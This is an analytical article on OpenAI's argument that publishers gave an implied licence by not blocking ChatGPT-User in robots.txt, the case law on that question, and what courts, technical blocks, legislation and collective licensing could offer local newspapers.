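OpenAI argues that even if Judge Stein finds that Browse's copying was not fair use, the publishers gave it an implied licence, because they knew how to keep Browse off their websites and chose for months not to. In *De Forest Radio v. United States*, a 1927 patent case, the Supreme Court held that an owner can grant a licence through any conduct from which someone else may properly infer consent. OpenAI says that leaving a text file unchanged was such conduct.

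### The robots.txt entry and OpenAI's three user agents

The file is robots.txt, in which a website tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch. Each visitor gives a name, its "user agent", and the file can address it by that name. Apte's how-to guide, which follows OpenAI's 2023 instructions, has the entry that refuses Browse:

```
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. Without it, the second line would forbid nothing. The entry applies only to ChatGPT-User, so it does not affect Google's crawler.

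OpenAI's current guide for website owners lists three user agents that matter here:

- ChatGPT-User visits a page when someone's question to ChatGPT calls for it.
- OAI-SearchBot crawls the web so that ChatGPT's search function can find pages and show them in answers.
- GPTBot collects pages that OpenAI may use to train its models.

A newspaper can block any of these and allow the others. If it allows both OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot, OpenAI may use one crawl for both search and training.

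### What the publishers knew in 2023

OpenAI announced web browsing for ChatGPT on March 23, 2023. *OpenAI Incorporates Web Search Into ChatGPT With Web Browser Plugin* (Nicastro, 2023) describes it as an experimental plugin for selected developers and paying subscribers. That month, OpenAI disclosed the name of the bot, ChatGPT-User, and said it would obey robots.txt. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Bot* (2023) told website owners on March 29 that they could block it.

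Times employees discussed the announcement on April 1, according to PPC Land. The Times then waited nearly a year to block OpenAI's user agent, apparently doing so only after it sued on December 27. In April 2024 it added a "hard block", which makes its server refuse requests from ChatGPT-User. The Intercept blocked OpenAI's agent in January 2024. OpenAI's public filing redacts the dates for the other three plaintiffs.

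OpenAI also cites a Reuters Institute finding that 48 percent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking its crawlers by the end of 2023. That supports its claim that publishers knew how to refuse, but so many refusals also gave OpenAI some reason to doubt that the other publishers were willing to have their work copied.

### Which copies the licence would cover

OpenAI claims a licence only for copies that Browse made before each publisher blocked it. This defence does not cover training, and it would not help Microsoft. Microsoft argues separately that publishers could have opted out of grounding.

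The consent defence is also weaker for the snippets, which make up most of the alleged Browse copies. They came from Bing, so blocking ChatGPT-User would not have stopped them, and a publisher's failure to block it is not evidence of consent to them. OpenAI could answer that publishers let Bing index their pages and knew that it displayed snippets. But publishers allowed Bing's crawler for a search engine that sent them readers, and for OpenAI's answer to work, their failure to block that crawler would also have to count as consent to another company's chatbot using the snippets.

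Even for the pages ChatGPT fetched, a licence for the early copies might not reduce damages much, because damages are counted per work. If Browse fetched an article in 2023 and again after the block, the publisher could still claim for that article.

### *Field v. Google* and *Parker v. Yahoo*

OpenAI's main precedent concerns the "Cached" links that Google used to put beside its search results, which opened Google's stored copy of a page. Blake Field, a Nevada lawyer, knew that a website could prevent this with a "no-archive" tag. In January 2004 he wrote 51 works in three days, registered the copyrights and posted them without the tag on a website whose robots.txt file allowed every crawler. He then sued Google for $2.55 million. Jones (2006) found in *Field v. Google Inc* that Field had "decided to manufacture a claim" and ruled for Google. The judge treated Field's choice to leave out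 the tag as a licence, because he knew how Google would use his pages and how to stop it.

The Times was in a similar position in that its staff knew about the announcement and could have kept ChatGPT-User out with two lines of text. Judge Jones also quoted a 1997 decision from Stein's own court, *Keane Dealer Services v. Harts*, for the view that a "lack of objection" can amount to a licence.

But Field wanted Google to copy his work, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the publishers wanted Browse to copy theirs. Google had offered cached links since 1998, so site owners could predict what would happen if they left out the tag, whereas ChatGPT's browsing feature was nine days old when the Times staff discussed it. Google also took down the cached links to Field's work as soon as it learned of the suit. And Field sued over the copies that users downloaded when they clicked on a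 cached link. He never objected to the copies that Google's crawler made when it visited his site, which are the closest equivalent to the pages Browse fetched.

A federal court in Pennsylvania followed *Field* two years later in *Parker v. Yahoo*, in which an author who had not used robots.txt sued Yahoo and Microsoft over cached pages. According to Pinsent Masons, the judge wrote that silence can be a licence, "especially where the plaintiff knows of the defendant's use and encourages it". OpenAI can more easily show that the publishers knew of its use than that they encouraged it.

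*Parker* is also a problem for OpenAI. The court dismissed most of the case (Proskauer, *Parker v. Search Engines, Part II*, 2008). But it let Parker pursue his claim over copies that the search engines kept displaying after he sued, because a lawsuit may revoke permission that nobody paid for. On that reasoning, any licence from the Times ended when it sued on December 27, 2023, whether or not its robots.txt file had changed.

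### *Associated Press v. Meltwater* on robots.txt

The closest New York decision, *AP v. Meltwater* (2013), favours the publishers. Meltwater, the clipping service that lost on fair use, also claimed an implied licence, arguing that the Associated Press had consented by not requiring the websites that carried its stories to use robots.txt. Judge Denise Cote of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected this argument.

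Cote started from a narrow test, under which an implied licence arises when one party creates a work at another's request, delivers it, and intends the other to copy and distribute it. Some courts are less strict but still require a "meeting of the minds". OpenAI did not commission any of the publishers' articles, so it has to rely on the less strict test.

She then gave several reasons why a missing robots.txt entry did not show agreement:

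- Meltwater's theory would make copyright owners responsible for preventing infringement, when the company that copies should have to show that it had permission.
- The same silence would license every crawler, whatever it did with the articles, and Meltwater had no evidence that robots.txt could express which uses an owner allowed.
- The Associated Press sold licences to some crawlers, so it and its customers would have to edit their files whenever the list changed.
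- Websites have good reason to stay open, because search engines bring them readers.

OpenAI replies in a footnote that Meltwater offered no expert evidence about robots.txt, and that OpenAI's separate user agents let publishers permit one use and refuse another, which Cote thought impossible. This is a fair answer to part of her second reason, because a publisher that admits Google's crawler and refuses ChatGPT-User has made its wishes fairly clear.

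But publishers had fewer choices in 2023 than they have now. GPTBot appeared that August and OAI-SearchBot in 2024. OpenAI's first instructions, which Search Engine Roundtable quotes, described ChatGPT-User as for "plugins in ChatGPT", and browsing was only one of those. Publishers also can't tell from a user agent's name how much text the visitor will take or how closely its answers will follow the article. To address this, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), a draft internet standard from August, proposes a "Content-Usage" line for robots.txt that would state which uses a site accepts. Search Engine World (2026) reports that OpenAI promised on October 30 to support a shared signal against AI training. That signal is not yet active and does not cover retrieval.

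OpenAI's footnote doesn't address Cote's other reasons, and OpenAI's growing list of user agents strengthens the third reason. The Intercept refused OpenAI's agent in January 2024, and later that year OpenAI added OAI-SearchBot for Browse. An entry naming only ChatGPT-User would not have covered OAI-SearchBot, but it would be strange to conclude that a publisher that had just refused one of Browse's agents consented to the next.

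Cote also thought the Associated Press's internal discussions of robots.txt would have made no difference. If Stein agrees, the Times's discussion on April 1 would help OpenAI much less.

Cote's decision does not bind Stein, though. She distinguished *Field* and *Parker* partly because the search engines in those cases honoured the tag, while Meltwater reserved the right to ignore some robots.txt instructions. OpenAI has a better record on this point because it had promised to obey them, but it dropped that promise for ChatGPT-User on December 9, 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* (2025). OpenAI now says that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person initiates each visit. The revision can't change what the Times's silence meant in 2023, but after December 2025 it would be hard to infer consent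 from a publisher's failure to post a refusal that OpenAI might disregard.

Techdirt's *Sorry Fair Use, Court Says News Clipping Service Infringes On AP Copyrights* criticised the ruling on robots.txt as a danger to real search engines, which also copy pages without asking. Cote's answer was that a crawler whose copying is fair use needs no licence. That reasoning makes OpenAI's fallback argument that publishers consented harder to win. Stein would reach it only after deciding that Browse's copying was not fair use, and OpenAI would then have to show that publishers had agreed to such copying without payment.

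### The publishers' objections

According to PayAuthors, the publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" regime and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. Someone who wants to copy a work does normally have to ask, but that rule doesn't by itself defeat the implied licence defence, because an implied licence is a form of permission. The publishers' objections matter more, though some are stronger than others.

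The terms of use could defeat the defence for the whole period if they were in place early enough. Cote held that Meltwater could not have relied on the Associated Press's silence when many of the websites it crawled prohibited commercial use. The Times also put a notice in its robots.txt file. Business Insider quoted the notice in 2024, and it prohibited automated scraping and the use of articles to develop AI without written permission. A crawler would skip the notice because it was in plain English, but OpenAI's staff could read it. Business Insider's report does not establish that the notice was there in April 2023.

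A publisher that blocks crawlers clearly refuses consent from that day on. For copies made earlier, the block helps OpenAI because it shows that the publisher could have refused sooner. Filing a lawsuit is an equally clear refusal, but the other four plaintiffs sued later than the Times.

OpenAI's defence is therefore strongest for the pages that ChatGPT fetched from the Times between April 1 and December 27, 2023. Even for those, OpenAI must prove it had a licence, and what the Times intended is a question of fact. OpenAI had also been negotiating with the newspaper for permission before the suit, so it had less reason to believe it already had permission. Stein seems unlikely to grant summary judgment on this defence, though he could leave it for a jury.

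### Why a publisher that blocks may still be copied

The defence assumes that publishers could effectively refuse. In 2023, a publisher could largely keep Browse off its own website, but it had less control over AI copying in general, because a robots.txt file governs only the site it sits on. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in a 2024 position paper, calling robots.txt "an incomplete solution" because many creators do not control the websites where their work appears. For example, if ProPublica blocked ChatGPT-User, ChatGPT could still fetch a ProPublica investigation from any outlet that had republished it and had not blocked the agent.

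Blocking Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, stops new copies of a publisher's pages but does not remove old ones from Common Crawl's web archive, and AI developers can download those without visiting the publisher's site. PPC Land reports that the archive also contains paywalled articles, because CCBot never runs the code that checks for a subscription. On April 29, 2026, the News/Media Alliance wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of publishers that wanted their material removed. According to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026), 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, had opted out. The plaintiffs say in their brief against OpenAI that they never authorised the archive and that its terms require users to follow the terms of the sites it copies.

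IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reported in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 41.3 percent of the sites it checked refused CCBot in 2026, slightly more than refused GPTBot. Those refusals came too late for any content that developers had already downloaded.

A crawler can also ignore robots.txt. Ziff Davis alleges that GPTBot did, although OpenAI tells advertisers that its crawlers stop immediately when robots.txt forbids access. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim under the part of the DMCA that forbids circumventing technical access controls in December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which a crawler can disregard without breaking through a barrier. Ziff Davis can still sue for copyright infringement, but the ruling means that publishers can use robots.txt to state an objection but not to enforce it. A hard block keeps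 out visitors that use known internet addresses, but a crawler that disguises itself can get past it.

A publisher that blocks crawlers can also lose readers. OpenAI says that websites that block OAI-SearchBot will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except as plain navigational links. A newspaper that kept its text out of Bing's index altogether would lose its place in Bing's search results. A publisher that stays open under those conditions may be accepting the copying so that readers can find it, so its openness is weak evidence that it agreed to the copying for its own sake. This argument is weaker for the Times in 2023, when OAI-SearchBot did not exist and blocking ChatGPT-User would not have affected the paper's place in Google or Bing.

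## What a firewall for local news would require

A refusal in robots.txt covers only the publisher's own website, and works only if a crawler's operator obeys it. A computer firewall is stricter because it checks traffic and admits only what its owner has approved. The equivalent for a community newspaper would prevent AI companies from training on its articles, or using them to answer questions, until the paper agreed. A court ruling, a statute, a technical block and a collective licence could each provide part of that protection, at very different costs to a small weekly.

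A newspaper can also give up its protection by accepting a platform's terms. According to the National Newspaper Association Foundation, the National Newspaper Association warned on October 17, 2026, that papers that kept using Meta's services under its new terms could in effect be letting the company use their content without payment. Five days later, News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Deliver Letter to Meta Demanding It Withdraw New Harmful Terms* (2026) announced a joint protest. Meta then paused the terms, which were due to take effect on November 20. A victory over OpenAI would have done little for a weekly that had accepted Meta's terms, because a company with a licence doesn't need a fair use defence.

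On October 27, three days before the Alliance filed its brief, the National Newspaper Association asked newspapers to complete a survey about AI scraping. The association was evidently still finding out how much copying its members faced.

### The local newspapers' suits and briefs

The largest group of local papers to sue did so on June 24, 2026. Kent Reporter's *Local newspapers’ AI lawsuit is a righteous battle* (2026) counts 35 publishers with around 400 small papers and says the case is before Judge Stein along with the other suits. The publishers allege that OpenAI and Microsoft copied their reporting without paying for it to train ChatGPT and Copilot, according to Constantin's *400 newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Copyright Fight Expands as Regional Newspapers Target OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) reports that The Seattle Times and Newsday, two larger regional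 papers, have since filed their own suit.

The June plaintiffs average more than 11 papers each. The lead plaintiff, Richner Communications, publishes over 70 community newspapers and related products, mainly on Long Island, according to the National Newspaper Association's *Product & Services Press Releases*. These companies are small compared with the Times, but many owners of a single weekly have even fewer resources.

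Richner Communications stresses in its complaint that the papers send reporters to council meetings and school board hearings, and carry "everyday stories of local civic life that national outlets do not cover". Their reporting is valuable for chatbot answers because it may be the only source on a subject such as a zoning vote, but that doesn't make the facts any easier to protect under *Feist*.

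Two groups of local news organisations made the same case to Stein in amicus briefs on October 30. America's Newspapers, a trade association, urged him to consider the stakes for local papers and the communities that depend on them, according to Editor and Publisher's *America’s Newspapers files amicus brief in OpenAI and Microsoft copyright litigation* (2026). The other brief argues that AI companies' unpaid use of news threatens community journalism. Its backers include associations of independent online publishers and Hispanic publications, the Institute for Rural Journalism and the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, according to Rebuild Local News' *Local News Publishers, Unions and Advocacy Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026).

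In February 2026, Rebuild Local News told the Senate Commerce Committee that about 3,500 newspapers had disappeared in twenty years, and that many communities had little or no reporting on their government, schools or courts. It reported 5.9 local journalists per 100,000 residents in Texas and 7.7 in Washington State. At the Texas rate, a county of 20,000 people would have about one local journalist.

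But most of those closures came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The figures show why losing more readers or advertising could close a paper that is already weak, but not that AI companies have caused such a loss. The fourth fair use factor also concerns the effect of the copying, not the general health of the industry. Keeping chatbots out also wouldn't bring back the classified advertising that papers lost to websites years earlier.

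### What a court ruling would be worth to a weekly

If Stein rejects fair use for training, retrieval or both, every local paper would be better placed to bargain, but none would get money from the ruling itself. The June plaintiffs would still have to prove their own claims, and a weekly that hasn't sued would have to bring a case, join a class action or hope for an offer.

The Kent Reporter says the Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuit since 2023. Split among the 35 publishers in the June suit, a $28 million bill would be $800,000 each, or $70,000 per paper. The actual cost could be much lower, because lawyers may agree to work for a share of any award and later plaintiffs can reuse some of what the Times uncovered, but a weekly still couldn't run such a case alone.

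The damages a newspaper could recover depend on whether it registered its copyrights in time. US law generally allows statutory damages only for works registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. A paper that missed those deadlines has to prove its actual loss or the infringer's profit from its articles, and for a weekly, either sum may not cover even the initial legal fees. The *Bartz* settlement similarly paid authors and publishers about $3,000 a book, but only for books that met its registration deadlines. A settlement with newspapers on those terms would exclude many of the smallest papers.

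The news plaintiffs' request to count damages per article also matters a great deal here. For a registered weekly that prints 30 articles of its own in each of 52 issues, damages for one year of infringement, at the usual minimum of $750 a work, come to $1.17 million if the court counts articles. If it counts issues, they come to $39,000, which would hardly justify a lawsuit.

### What a technical block costs

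A weekly newspaper can block AI crawlers without waiting for a court ruling. Editing robots.txt costs nothing, and Cloudflare has offered a one-click block on AI crawlers since 2024, including on its free plan. *AI bots ignored our "do not enter" sign* (Nakashima, 2026) reports that Bay City News, a small newsroom in the San Francisco Bay Area, managed to block AI bots after finding that they ignored its notice. A small staff can therefore do this work, though someone has to keep up with new crawlers.

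The larger drawback is that some readers never see the paper's name. *Your AI blocking rules are making editorial decisions* (Michelson, 2026) describes a study of 44 news sites across eight AI search products. Blocking rules did not always have the effect publishers expected, and Michelson warns that they can influence which sources replace a publisher's missing journalism. Michelson's firm, Five Blocks, advises clients on their online reputations and so has an interest in visibility, but the warning is sensible, particularly for local news. If the newspaper that tested the wells on Route 9 blocks ChatGPT, a resident who asks whether the water is safe may get an answer based on the county's website, where the county says it is safe.

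Blocking can also damage the public record. Large publishers, including the Times and The Guardian, began blocking the Internet Archive because they feared that AI companies would take articles from its stored copies. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reported that hundreds of local outlets were also blocking it by June 2026. The Times will presumably keep its own archive, but when a weekly closes and stops paying for its website, the Internet Archive's copy may be the only one left online. For an industry that has lost 3,500 papers, that is a lot to risk to close one of several routes to its articles.

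### What Congress could add

The News/Media Alliance is promoting a bill called the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act and has a resource centre for it on its website. The name suggests that the bill targets crawlers that conceal their identity. Banning disguise would make technical blocks more effective, since a server can refuse only the visitors it recognises. The ban would not by itself stop a crawler that identifies itself accurately and ignores robots.txt. For that, Congress would have to make a publisher's refusal binding. Stein has held that the DMCA's rule on access controls does not do this.

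How much such a law would help a weekly paper would depend largely on who enforces it. If the paper has to sue, it faces the same legal bills as before, and it must first find out who sent a crawler designed to hide its owner. Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission or state attorneys general would spare it both problems, but only if they took an interest in small papers.

Coffey, who runs the Alliance, also argues for disclosure in *To protect AI, Congress must act*, so that users would know where their information comes from and whether an AI company had excluded some sources because of bias. Disclosure could help small publishers even more than users, because a weekly newspaper could look itself up in a public list of sources. Without such a list, the news plaintiffs needed years of discovery and teams of experts to trace their articles through OpenAI's datasets.

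A law requiring payment for training would face stronger opposition. America's Newspapers backed the White House's AI framework in the spring, and its chair, Matt McMillan, praised the administration for recognising the importance of original journalism, according to Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Framework would protect news organizations from artificial intelligence* (2026). But in the same framework, the White House takes the view that training is lawful, and Lowenstein Sandler describes AI training as an administration-level policy priority. Rules on disguised crawlers or disclosure would not directly contradict that policy, so they probably have better prospects than a compulsory fee.

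### How collective licensing could work

AI companies are unlikely to negotiate with thousands of weeklies one at a time. Under a collective licence, an organisation gathers the rights of many publishers, licenses them as a package and divides the money among the publishers. Music has been licensed this way for over a century. A radio station, for example, buys one licence from a body such as ASCAP instead of negotiating with every songwriter.

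News publishers who license their work jointly risk breaking antitrust law, because an agreement on price between competitors may be price-fixing. The Congressional Research Service's *Stop the Presses?* describes bills from 2021 that would have let news publishers negotiate jointly with online platforms. None became law. Joint licensing can still be legal without an exemption. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to treat the music industry's package licences as automatically unlawful, partly because they created a product that no songwriter could sell alone. Songwriters also remained free to make their own deals. A voluntary scheme for newspapers would have to account for both points, and publishers could not safely agree to boycott a company that refused to buy.

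The News/Media Alliance already offers members a licensing framework with ProRata. That gives a small paper a contract it could not have negotiated alone, but ProRata is a willing buyer. A collective licence gives publishers no leverage over OpenAI unless the law requires OpenAI to have one or the licence includes material OpenAI can't fetch from the web.

The formula for dividing the money could matter to a weekly as much as the total:

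- Payment per article. At the roughly $40 a work that Amazon's deal with the Times implies, a weekly with 1,560 articles a year would receive $62,400, enough to pay for a reporter in many places.
- Payment per use. If a chatbot drew on the weekly's site for 1,000 answers a month and paid a cent each time, the paper would receive $120 a year.

The first figure is too high, since Amazon was paying for the Times's name, archive and recipes as well as its daily output. The second uses an invented price. But the gap between the two shows how a licence that covers every local paper on equal terms could still leave most of them with almost nothing.

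Payment per use rewards a paper for being the only source on its town, because a chatbot that can't retrieve the paper's articles may be unable to say what the school board decided. Payment for training would not reward this, so a small paper's bargaining power lies mostly in retrieval, although few people ask about any one school board.

### Whether licensing would favour the largest publishers

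R Street Institute's *Local News Could Lose in The New York Times vs. OpenAI Case* (2026) claims that letting the Times's broad copyright claims proceed might harm local papers. R Street, a free-market think tank, published the piece less than three weeks after the Justice Department sided with OpenAI. The department argues that licence fees would favour large legacy publishers.

The economics support them up to a point. Every contract has fixed costs, such as lawyers' time and the work of connecting a publisher's feed. If those come to $50,000, an AI company will pay them for a $20 million agreement, but not for a deal with a weekly whose articles are worth $5,000 to it. The company can exclude the weekly instead, which would then get neither a fee nor whatever readers the chatbot's links had been sending, while a bigger competitor got money to hire reporters.

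Something like this may already be happening. Axios discloses a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI that focuses mostly on expanding Axios's local coverage. That is good for residents if it pays for reporting nobody else was doing, but it also means OpenAI is helping to fund a national competitor to existing local papers.

Local newsrooms also use AI, and would suffer if licensing made it worse or more expensive. Frazier (2026) argues in *The AI Newsroom* that AI could either speed the decline of local journalism or revive it, but that it can only revive it if news organisations redesign how they gather, produce and deliver news around AI. A one-reporter weekly might gain more from a cheap tool that searches council minutes than from a licence fee. If licence fees are as small a part of AI companies' spending as the publishers say, they would add little to the price of such a tool.

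A weekly that earns nothing from AI companies today doesn't become poorer merely because the Times is paid more. To show harm, R Street's side would have to show that the weekly loses traffic, advertising or staff as a result, and a paper that gets few readers from chatbots has little traffic to lose. Local publishers and their associations have also made their own judgement by suing or supporting the plaintiffs. That judgement deserves some weight, though an association naturally hopes its members will be among those who get paid.

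A ruling for OpenAI would not put large and small publishers on an equal footing either. Publishers could still sell access to real-time and paywalled material, as the Justice Department notes, but the best placed have strong paywalls, well-organised archives and engineers to run a data feed. A weekly that puts its articles on an open website has much less to sell. Copyright gives it a claim that doesn't depend on that technology, even if the claim is expensive to enforce. The department's concern about large publishers therefore supports cheap collective licensing more than free use.

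In *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, Sulzberger, the publisher of the Times, complains that the profession has been "too fragmented in the face of abuses by AI companies". The Times made its own deal with Amazon, so small papers can reasonably ask whether large ones would join a common licence. A package without the Times would be much easier for an AI company to refuse.

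Even if the money were divided fairly among publishers, it might not produce more reporting, because an owner could use it to pay off debt. The blog post *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI* asks whether the publishers bringing these suits give a fair deal to the people who created the work. Rebuild Local News, which supports the copyright claims, also promotes tax credits for employing local journalists. A paper gets these only if it has reporters on its payroll. Congress considered such a credit in 2021 but dropped it from the bill it passed the following year. A credit would not block crawlers, but a weekly could claim it without registering an article, hiring a copyright lawyer or finding out what OpenAI had copied.
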